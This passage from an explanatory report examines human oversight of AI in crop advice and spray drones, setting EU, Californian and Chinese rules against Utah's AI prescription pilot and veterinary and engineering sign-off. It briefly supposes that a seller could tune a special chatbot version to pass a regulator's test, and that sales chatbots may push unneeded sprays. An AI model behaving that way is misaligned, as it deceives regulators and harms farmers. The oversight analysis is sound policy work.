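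If the seller's own agronomist had to approve the chatbot's plans, she would still catch some dangerous mistakes. She would do less to prevent overselling, because the company that benefits from the draft also pays her. An independent agronomist is a better check on overselling, but she is under pressure too, because a farmer who pays for a consultation usually wants a solution and may not come back to an adviser who keeps refusing.

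Outsiders can test software more cheaply than they can test a sales force. A regulator could give a seller's chatbot 200 cases in which independent agronomists agree that no spraying is needed. If it recommended a product in 60 of them, and a comparable chatbot with no products to sell did so in 20, the regulator could ask the seller to explain the difference. Testers would need to repeat the test after every update and use the same version farmers use, since a company could otherwise tune a special version for the test.

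Separation would also be harder to define for a chatbot than for a shop. Under the French rule of 2021, a seller could tell a farmer the dose given on the label but could not advise the farmer to use the product. A chatbot can quickly go from stating the dose to giving advice if the farmer then asks, "so should I spray on Thursday?" The rule would have to cover whole conversations, and an inspector would need access to the logs.

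AI also weakens the measure that Quebec relied on, the share of justifications that were defective. Agronomists took three years to bring it down from 74% to 24%. A language model could fill in all 23 items in seconds, including a fluent analysis of alternatives that nobody had actually considered, and the defect rate could fall close to zero even if no decisions improved. An inspector would learn more by picking a few prescriptions and asking for evidence from the field, such as dated photographs of the weeds or a count of insects in traps.

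## What AI and machinery law requires of farm tools

Pesticide law controls who may advise on, sell or apply a product, while AI and machinery law controls the tool, including its design and the duties of the organisation using it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*. A chatbot that gives crop advice is not normally high-risk. Some spraying machines may be, but since July 2026 the Act has left most of their requirements to machinery, tractor and aviation law.

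### What the overseer must be able to do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

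Article 14 then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies the list to the cooperative's agronomist, as if her chatbot were high-risk.

| Ability in Article 14 | What the provider might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | error rates for each crop and type of product |
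| Stay aware of automation bias | training that includes wrong but convincing plans |
| Interpret the output correctly | a link from each product to its label |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | a refusal that the drone contractor cannot bypass |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | a button that stops all plans from going out |

The provider must also supply instructions that describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.

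Article 14 does not set a catch rate, and in general it does not require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, so a system with a working veto could comply. The only exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

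Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define competence or require a licence. For a spray plan, a reasonable reading is that the overseer knows herbicides, that her refusal is final, and that she has enough time and someone to consult. Competence and authority roughly match knowledge and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Article 26 has no equivalent of their condition about intentions, so an agronomist whose bonus depends on herbicide sales could still qualify.

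The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property or the environment, so a ruined field might count. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

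### Is a crop-advice chatbot high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. None of its entries mentions farming, pesticides or technical advice. A chatbot that tells a farmer what to spray on sesame therefore falls outside the annex, even if its advice could do serious damage.

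The same cooperative could still run a high-risk system. Annex III covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness or allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. The cooperative would have to assign a competent overseer if it used AI to decide whether a member could have a loan for herbicide, but not if it used AI to recommend which herbicide he should buy.

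The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, and must consider, among other criteria, how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. The Act presumes that outcomes harming health, safety or fundamental rights are not easily reversible, but this presumption does not cover a dead crop. The Commission can also add uses only within the eight existing areas, so it could not add crop advice by itself. Parliament and the Council would have to create a new area. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether new areas are needed.

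A farmer using a chatbot for his business is a deployer under the Act, because the exemption for personal use does not cover professional activity. But Article 26 applies only to deployers of high-risk systems, so a European farmer in Wu's position would not have had to arrange any oversight. Some lighter duties do apply to chatbots, including a duty to tell users they are dealing with AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Wu already knew he was asking an AI system, so this notice would not have alerted him that its answer was wrong.

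A system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a *safety component* of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that chooses where a farm machine sprays chemicals may be a safety component, even if its maker intended only to save chemicals, because it could endanger people nearby if it failed to account for them. Software for forecasting yields or optimising irrigation is normally not a safety component.

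The guidelines are a draft from May, before the July amendment. They leave some doubt about crops because they exclude "purely financial loss" from the dangers that count but include damage to property, and the loss of a sesame crop is both. The amended Act doesn't settle the question. Its definition of a safety component still refers to the safety of "persons or property", but a new paragraph on malfunctions refers only to "health and safety". A manufacturer could use this ambiguity to argue that killing a customer's crop is not a safety matter. The argument would be weaker if the spray drifted onto a neighbour's garden while people were in it.

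A chatbot that only displays a plan is not a component of any machine. It could become one if it sends the plan straight to a sprayer, because the Commission's draft covers software supplied as an add-on or a remote service. A cooperative that connected a general chatbot to its sprayers might also become the provider of a high-risk system, since the Act transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The chatbot's original developer would normally have to share information about known failures, but it can avoid that duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

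### Later deadlines and separate rules for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to begin. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

| High-risk because of | Original date | New date |
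|---|---|---|
| a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind anyone. After these dates, a model already on the market is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers machines made later if the maker sold at least one of the same type before the deadline.

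The amendment made a more lasting change for machinery by moving the EU's machinery law from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, but almost none of them apply to products under Section B laws, so those laws have to include equivalent rules. Cooley describes the change as resolving the overlap between two sets of requirements that machinery makers had faced. Tractors and drones were already in Section B, under the laws on farm vehicles and civil aviation.

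The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They do not have to reflect Article 26, which sets duties for those who use AI systems. The corresponding provisions for tractors and drones also refer to the design requirements but not to Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled sprayer may therefore have to design it for effective oversight, but the AI Act will not require the farm using it to assign a competent overseer.

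A reasonable explanation is that product law mainly governs what manufacturers may sell, while other laws, such as those on workplace safety and pilot licensing, cover users. But the laws on users mostly concern injury to people, and a farm could comply with them without having anyone who understands herbicides review the plan.

### Decisions about people and decisions about fields

Data protection law has a different rule on human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is an online loan application that software rejects without anyone reading it. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can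 contest the decision.

A spray plan rarely meets these conditions. It is about a field, and a company that owns a farm has no rights under the GDPR. The GDPR does protect a self-employed farmer, and records of his land may be personal data. Losing a whole crop could also affect him as much as being refused a loan. But in a case like Wu's, the farmer decides whether to spray, so the decision is not solely automated.

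The best argument for applying Article 22 comes from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that an automatically generated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A farmer who follows a chatbot completely also draws strongly on its output. But the lender uses the score to decide about somebody else, who can't stop it, whereas the farmer can ignore the chatbot's plan. Article 22 would fit better if a cooperative's software refused a member credit or crop insurance.

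Even where Article 22 applies, a person who intervenes afterwards cannot save a crop that has already been sprayed, though they can approve a loan that a bank first refused.

California's privacy regulations are more specific about what the human has to do. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in a "significant decision" about a person. "Substantially replace" means using the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

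| Rule | What the human needs | Must the human examine each case? | Does it cover a spray plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | competence, training, authority, support and the means to override | not in general | not if a chatbot only gives advice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | according to EU regulators' guidance, authority and competence to change the decision | yes, if the decision is to escape the rule | rarely |
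| California | ability to interpret the output, and authority to change the decision | yes, if the decision is to escape the rule | no |

The significant decisions in California's regulations concern finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, so the regulations do not cover farm advice. But the wording of California's definition would be useful in a farm rule because it describes what the reviewer does, while Article 14 describes what the system lets her do. An agronomist who approved a plan in 15 seconds, without looking at the label or the field's history, could have every ability on the Article 14 list and still not meet California's definition.

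The test also gives businesses a reason to review outputs properly, because a company can avoid the regulations only if someone analyses each case rather than merely clicking "approve". An inspector would still have trouble proving how carefully the reviewer had read a file. The time spent on each case and the share of outputs changed would be useful evidence, though neither shows whether the reviewer was right.

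### Driverless tractors and sprayers

Under the laws on autonomous machinery, someone should be able to stop the machine, but the laws differ on where that person should be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, allows the person to be away from the machine. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, six days later than the date first published, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy.

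The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as a machine that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement while its essential safety functions remain active. Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function*, which lets a person receive information and alerts and give commands remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or through something like a camera. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. It must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

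Under the last requirement, the machine cannot move until supervision is switched on. Once it is working, the supervisor has only a veto and does not have to watch continuously. The information they receive must be complete and accurate about the machine's operation, movement and safe position. That information would help if a robot sprayer approached a ditch or a person, but not necessarily if the tank held the wrong herbicide.

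The regulation also requires machines that apply pesticides to let the operator control and immediately stop the application, to apply the intended dose accurately, and to limit drift. These rules cover how well the machine carries out a plan, so a sprayer that meets them will still apply the wrong herbicide to the whole crop if the plan calls for it.

Tractors have their own approval law, so the supervisory function matters mainly for machines such as self-propelled sprayers and field robots. Some of the AI in these machines needs an independent assessment before sale, including safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the sprayer could need this assessment. Software that chooses the herbicide probably would not, because its purpose is not to keep people safe.

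California has required much closer supervision. Its workplace safety rules require self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have an operator stationed at the controls. An exception covers machines that follow a furrow at no more than two miles an hour, if the operator is within ten feet of the controls and has a good view of any workers. In 2022 the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a petition from Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can drive themselves, to relax the rule. The rule was still in force in 2025.

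Supporters of the rule point out that a driver can see a worker bending down between the rows, and that regulators have little independent evidence about how reliably sensors detect one. Manufacturers reply that removing the driver spares that person exposure to dust, noise and pesticide. Both arguments are about injuries. A driver in the cab could still spray the wrong herbicide over the entire field, because the presence rule does not require the driver to know anything about the product.

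### Who may fly a spray drone

Drone pilots need some training nearly everywhere, but the amount that covers pesticides varies. In the United States, a pilot who sprays crops by drone generally needs a federal remote pilot certificate, and the operation needs a separate agricultural certificate. The knowledge test for the agricultural certificate includes the effects of farm chemicals on plants, animals and people. The test covers general principles, so a pilot who passes it may still not check how a particular chemical affects a particular crop, such as fomesafen on sesame, before spraying.

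California adds its own certificate for pilots who apply pesticides, with apprentice and journeyman grades. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Advisory Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records 18 new apprentice certificates from June to early September 2025, 14 of them for drones, and three new journeyman certificates, all for drones. These numbers are small for a state with so much farmland, but 17 of the 21 new certificates were for drones.

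The state is also designing an easier route for private applicators, who are typically farmers treating their own land. A law, AB 1016, provides for an accredited training programme but sets no deadline for starting it. A committee had held its first meeting on the requirements by September 2025. The committee could include a check of product, crop and method in the course, which would be useful because a private applicator may have nobody else to review the plan.

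China's 2024 drone regulations exempt people who fly ordinary farm drones from the usual pilot's licence. Instead, the drone's manufacturer must train and test them on content set by the aviation and agriculture authorities, then issue an operating certificate. A manufacturer knows its machine well but has less reason to teach customers when not to spray. News accounts of the Chuzhou case do not say who flew the drone or whether the pilot had a certificate.

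The EU's 2009 pesticide directive goes further and bans aerial spraying, with exceptions. To qualify for an exception, the user must show that there is no viable alternative, or that aerial spraying has clear advantages for health or the environment. The member state must also have specifically approved the pesticide for aerial use, which addresses the combination of product and method that ruined Wu's crop. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the ban for some drones.

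An authority first approves the user's general plan, and the user then asks permission for each spraying, giving the time, product and amount. But member states may treat a request as approved if the authority doesn't answer by a set deadline. In states that do this, the authority can stop a spraying only by refusing the request in time, so a request can be approved because the office is too busy to reply.

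### How much a drone sprays before someone stops it

The value of a veto depends on how quickly the supervisor uses it. The area sprayed before the drone stops is

area = work rate × number of drones × delay

The delay has three parts: the time until a sign of trouble appears, the time until the supervisor notices it, and the time needed to stop the drone.

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, has advertised that its Agras T40 can spray 320 mu (21.3 hectares) of open fields an hour. At that rate, one drone would cover Wu's 150 mu in 28 minutes. The table uses the cooperative's invented loss of $20,000 for ten hectares and assumes that every sprayed plant dies.

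| Delay | Area sprayed | Share of the field | Crop lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.18 ha | 2% | $360 |
| 2 minutes | 0.7 ha | 7% | $1,400 |
| 10 minutes | 3.6 ha | 36% | $7,100 |
| 28 minutes | 10 ha | 100% | $20,000 |

Drones often work more slowly than their advertised rate because fields have awkward corners and crews must change batteries. But a drone covers ground faster than its hourly average while it is spraying. At seven metres a second with an 11-metre swath, it treats 77 square metres a second, or nearly half a hectare a minute.

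More drones leave less time to react. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed Hylio, a Texas drone maker, to have one pilot fly three large spray drones at once. Three machines working at the T40's rate would finish Wu's field in under ten minutes. The pilot would also have to watch information from all three, which might increase the delay.

The damage in Chuzhou took about a day to show, so only a planned pause could have made the veto useful. A T40 has a 40-litre tank, so at 15 litres a hectare it has to refill after about 2.7 hectares. Stopping there until the next day would have limited the damage to roughly a quarter of the field. A trial strip would have been better still, if the weather allowed a second day of spraying.

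### A stop button or a lock before take-off

A software lock could check the plan before the drone takes off. The pilot would enter or scan each product, and the software would already have the field's crop on record. It would check the plan against each product's registration, including the method of application, and let the pump start only if the plan passed. Drone software can already block flights near airports, so blocking the pump is not technically difficult.

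Finding out what is in the tank is harder. Chinese pesticide containers have carried scannable codes since 2018, but a code identifies only the container, so a farmer in a hurry could scan a permitted product and use another. Suppose the database recognises 90% of forbidden combinations and pilots enter the correct details 90% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, the lock stops 81% of bad plans and saves an average of $16,200 per bad plan. A stop button used after ten minutes would save about $12,900, but only if the supervisor could see the error.

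| Error | Stop button during spraying | Lock before take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide not permitted on the crop | too late if damage shows the next day | prevents it if the details are correct |
| Aimed-use herbicide sprayed from the air | too late, for the same reason | prevents it if the database records the method |
| Drone crosses the field boundary | saves most of the neighbour's crop | no help |
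| Wind rises during the flight | limits the drift | no help without a wind sensor |
| Permitted herbicide, but too few weeds to justify it | no help | no help |

The stop button and the check of product against crop therefore catch mostly different errors, and a spray drone should have both. So far, the law has focused mainly on the stop button. Article 14 mentions one explicitly, and the supervisor's role under the Machinery Regulation is mainly to stop the machine. Neither these laws nor the American and Chinese pilot rules described above require anyone to check the product against the crop.

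A lock would also block a lawful treatment if the database were out of date, and a grower who lost a crop to weeds while waiting for a correction would have good reason to be angry. Letting the pilot override the lock would solve that problem but turn it into a warning, which Wu's experience suggests people can ignore. DJI similarly replaced its automatic no-fly barriers in the United States with alerts in January 2025, leaving the decision to the pilot. For spraying, a better compromise would be to let an agronomist release the lock and record her reason. She would then see only the plans that failed the check.

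The choice of checkpoint matters more when software arranges the whole job. An AI *agent* might read the forecast, choose a herbicide, order it, book the drone and start the flight, all from one instruction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build such systems, argues that later review can be insufficient where an action is irreversible. This is a problem for any company that plans to let its agents work freely and inspect the logs afterwards, because a farmer can return herbicide ordered by mistake but can't recover it once it has been sprayed.

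The farm agent could check the weather and compare prices without interruption, then wait for a person's approval before starting the pump, because nobody can undo that step. The approval should cover the exact product, dose and field, and should lapse if the agent changes any of them. The usual objection is that asking a person to approve every step defeats the purpose of an agent and soon leads to automatic clicking, which is a good reason to limit approval to the steps that can't be undone.

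Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing everything an agent can do outside its own software, the systems it connects to, and the people it affects. That list would immediately show the farm agent's irreversible step. The AI Act could still fail to classify the agent as high-risk, because Annex III is organized by area of use and farming is not one of its eight areas. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so a company building one for farms would have to decide for itself where to require approval.

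## Expert approval in medicine, veterinary practice and engineering

American doctors, veterinarians and engineers already sign off on decisions that are hard to undo, such as prescriptions, medicated animal feed and building designs. AI now does part of the work that leads to these decisions, and Utah has agreed to let it renew some prescriptions before a doctor has looked at them. The professions differ in what the person signing must know, and some of their rules would suit crop advice better than others.

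### Utah's automated renewals

In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot, and the prescription renewal system went live in January 2026. It can extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a drug a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

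The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although it is titled a draft, sets out the renewal procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the bottle. The system compares this information with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the drug may be causing complications. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal back to a doctor.

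The original list had 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It left out controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes metformin and levothyroxine, and doctors normally order regular blood tests for patients who take them. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

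Doctors review less as the pilot advances. Utah later approved a similar scheme for Nolla Health, whose system writes first prescriptions for acne creams (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne creams |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | first 250 patients | first 100 patients |
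| 2: the system issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews them afterwards | next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| 3: a doctor reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | a sample each week |

The first stage is an approval gate. From the second stage on, the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company advances only if it meets all the agreed benchmarks. Utah has also tightened the rule for Doctronic. Under the original plan, Doctronic could have advanced after 250 cases spread over the whole list of drugs, or little more than one per drug. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. This is a clear improvement, because a good record with birth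 control is poor evidence of how the system will perform with blood thinners.

Even so, finding no serious errors in 250 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, assuming the reviewing doctors noticed every serious error. If they caught only 34%, as the doctors in Chanda's study did, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%.

### What the first results measure

The pilot was still in its first stage in August 2026. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more, while the state said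 it was in no hurry.

The state also reports that either a first or a second doctor thought 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate. This figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets a fairer standard, that companies should publish both how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other.

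Neither percentage measures the share of the AI's errors that reviewers caught. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But doctors were approving every renewal at the time, so this is evidence about the safety of doctors and AI together, not the AI alone.

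### Is a renewal routine?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the state to suspend the pilot. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The next day, the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

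That reply covers only the first stage, and the critics are more worried about the later ones. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness, and that chance is lost if no doctor reviews the request when it is made. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that human review becomes intermittent instead of continuous.

Utah's better argument is that ordinary renewals get less attention than the critics suppose. Its memorandum describes clinicians who, when covering for colleagues, approve requests from a queue with limited review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. But Utah concedes in the memorandum that these comparisons are limited. A pharmacist usually meets the patient, and missing records matter most in the care of chronic illness.

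Utah considered requiring Doctronic to obtain either the patient's full medical record or a video appointment. It decided to recommend these instead, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. It proposed extra safeguards for riskier drugs. For example, patients on the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

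Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but after the first stage that physician may not have read it before it goes out. Utah states in its published answers that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This arrangement falls short of expert sign-off because the named physician has approved a procedure, not the individual renewal.

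How federal law applies is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### Clinical software a doctor can check

Much medical AI only recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor then signs the order. Whether the FDA regulates such software depends partly on how well the doctor can check it. A 2016 law exempts some of this software from the rules on medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

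Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates the software as a device unless it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

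To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, the patients it suits and the inputs it needs, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Hooper Lundy, another law firm. A single recommendation is quicker to use but gives the doctor no alternatives to compare it with.

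The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can review the basis for its recommendation, according to the National Law Review. A doctor with two minutes to decide may have no time to read any of the sources on the screen. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined "time-critical". The guidance also does not cover tools for patients and consumers, so it has no test for the medical equivalent of Wu's chatbot.

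The FDA's test, like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is about what software lets people do, so a doctor can accept a recommendation from exempt software without opening any of its sources. Language models add another difficulty because they can write convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers.

### The veterinarian who knows the herd

Veterinary law requires the expert to know the farm, which the agronomist in her office did not. American farmers need a *veterinary feed directive* to give their animals certain drugs in feed. Since January 2017 these drugs have included all the feed antibiotics that are also important in human medicine, because overuse on farms can breed resistant bacteria that infect people. A licensed veterinarian signs the directive, and the feed supplier may not release the medicated feed without it.

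Federal regulations require the directive to list the farm, the drug, the kind of animal and the approximate number to be treated. It also includes the reason for treatment, the dose, the duration and an expiry date, normally no more than six months away. The veterinarian, the farmer and the supplier each keep a copy for two years. This rule is stricter than Brazil's for agronomists because the veterinarian cannot authorise a use that is not on the drug's label.

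The veterinarian must also have an established relationship with the farmer and the animals. Under the federal definition, this means she has taken responsibility for treatment decisions, knows enough for at least a preliminary diagnosis, and is available if the treatment fails. She must have examined the animals recently or made timely visits to where they live, but she does not have to examine every one. A state's own definition applies instead if it contains the same key elements. The FDA holds that video calls alone do not satisfy the federal definition.

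Software can read an animal's X-rays or listen for coughing in a pig barn, and it could draft a directive in seconds, but the law still requires a veterinarian who knows the herd to sign it. This requirement matters more than it would in human medicine, because the FDA does not have to approve devices for animals before companies sell them. A company can sell an image-reading program for cattle without the clearance it would need for people, so the veterinarian may be the first independent person to check the program's work.

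Using these drugs without a valid directive violates federal law. A first conviction can bring up to a year in prison, but inspections and warning letters are more likely. State boards can also suspend or revoke a veterinarian's licence.

### The engineer's seal

An engineer's *seal* is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. In most of the United States, building authorities require one on the structural drawings for larger buildings. Engineers may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*. The national council of licensing boards defines this in its model law as direct control and personal supervision, but each state writes its own version of the law.

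Opinions differ on whether an engineer can take responsible charge of a finished design. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing drawings prepared by someone else is not enough, and that the engineer must take part from conception to completion. Florida's less strict rule requires the engineer either to make the decisions personally or to review and approve them, including the alternatives considered, before anyone carries them out. She must also be able to answer questions about those decisions in enough detail to show she was competent to make them. An engineer who wants to reuse another's sealed design under her own seal must be able to prove she has recreated all the work, including calculations and site visits.

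The society's ethics board applied the principle to AI in 2024, in a case where an engineer used AI drafting software to prepare design documents and sealed them after only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software itself. It also found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI unless the contract requires it. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise holds that AI cannot replace a professional engineer's judgement.

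An engineer who seals a design without properly checking it can lose their licence. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the steel hanger rods had doubled the load on the connections that failed. The engineer who had sealed the drawings argued that, by custom, the steel fabricator designed such connections. Missouri still revoked his licence and the project engineer's, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

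### What would work for crops

| | Examination in person | Independence from the seller | Time per case | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's renewals | not for each renewal, though patients need a visit or video call at intervals | the reviewers are the company's physicians | no minimum | the state can end the pilot, but waives some conduct rules for named prescribers |
| Clinical software | left to the doctor | no requirement | enough to review the basis | the FDA can act against the seller |
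| Feed directive | recent examination or timely farm visits | the veterinarian may also sell the feed | no minimum | licence discipline, prosecution |
| Engineer's seal | where the work requires it | the engineer may work for the design firm | no minimum, but involvement in the decisions | fines, loss of licence |

These professions rely mostly on the signer's risk of losing a licence, rather than on keeping the signer separate from the business that profits. Quebec made much the same choice. The professions also let the signer decide how long to spend on each case, although an engineer who spent only seconds on a design would struggle to show responsible charge.

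The veterinarian's relationship with the farm is the best model for crop advice. An expert can get to know a field before an emergency, just as a veterinarian can get to know a herd. If the cooperative's agronomist walked each member's land before the season, she would know the soil, drainage, previous crops and neighbours' fields. She could then judge a plan from the office with a few recent photographs.

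Crops have no equivalent of a patient's medical record. The Utah memorandum distinguishes the full record, which includes test results and doctors' notes, from Surescripts, which mainly shows what a pharmacy dispensed. A farmer's pesticide receipts are like the Surescripts data. They might show that he bought fomesafen, but not whether he sprayed it on soybeans or in which field. A spraying register is better if he keeps it properly. Utah's approach of narrowing the drug list is worth copying when the record is missing. The cooperative could refuse to recommend any herbicide that persists in soil, or is sensitive to what grew there before, unless the member has records for that field.

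Relaxing approval in stages is harder to apply to herbicide plans. If a doctor finds a mistake in yesterday's 90-day renewal, the patient can usually stop after one or two tablets, but by the time an agronomist finds fomesafen in yesterday's sesame plan, the crop is already dying. Utah's officials say they are less willing to test AI where harm is hard to undo, and by that principle herbicide plans should keep some check before the flight at every stage. Once the evidence was good enough, the agronomist could stop reading every plan, as long as software still compared each one with the label or the farmer sprayed a trial strip first.

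Farming has one advantage in collecting that evidence, because herbicide damage often shows within days or weeks, while the wrong blood-pressure tablet may cause harm over years. But farmers spray a given crop for only a few weeks a year. If the cooperative required 250 reviewed plans for each combination of crop and product, maize might reach that number in one season and sesame might take ten. Pooling the crops would save time, but it would repeat the mistake Utah corrected when it separated the groups of drugs.

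Short spraying windows make same-day review difficult, and the FDA's concern about urgent decisions also applies to an agronomist who has forty plans to review and good weather only until noon. Medicine and veterinary practice both address this by doing more of the work beforehand. A feed directive can last for months, and Nolla's system can choose only from treatments that were approved in advance. The cooperative's agronomist could spend the winter approving combinations of crop, product, dose and method, with limits on growth stage and weather. If the chatbot could recommend only those combinations, then during the season she would need to review only the requests that fell outside the list.

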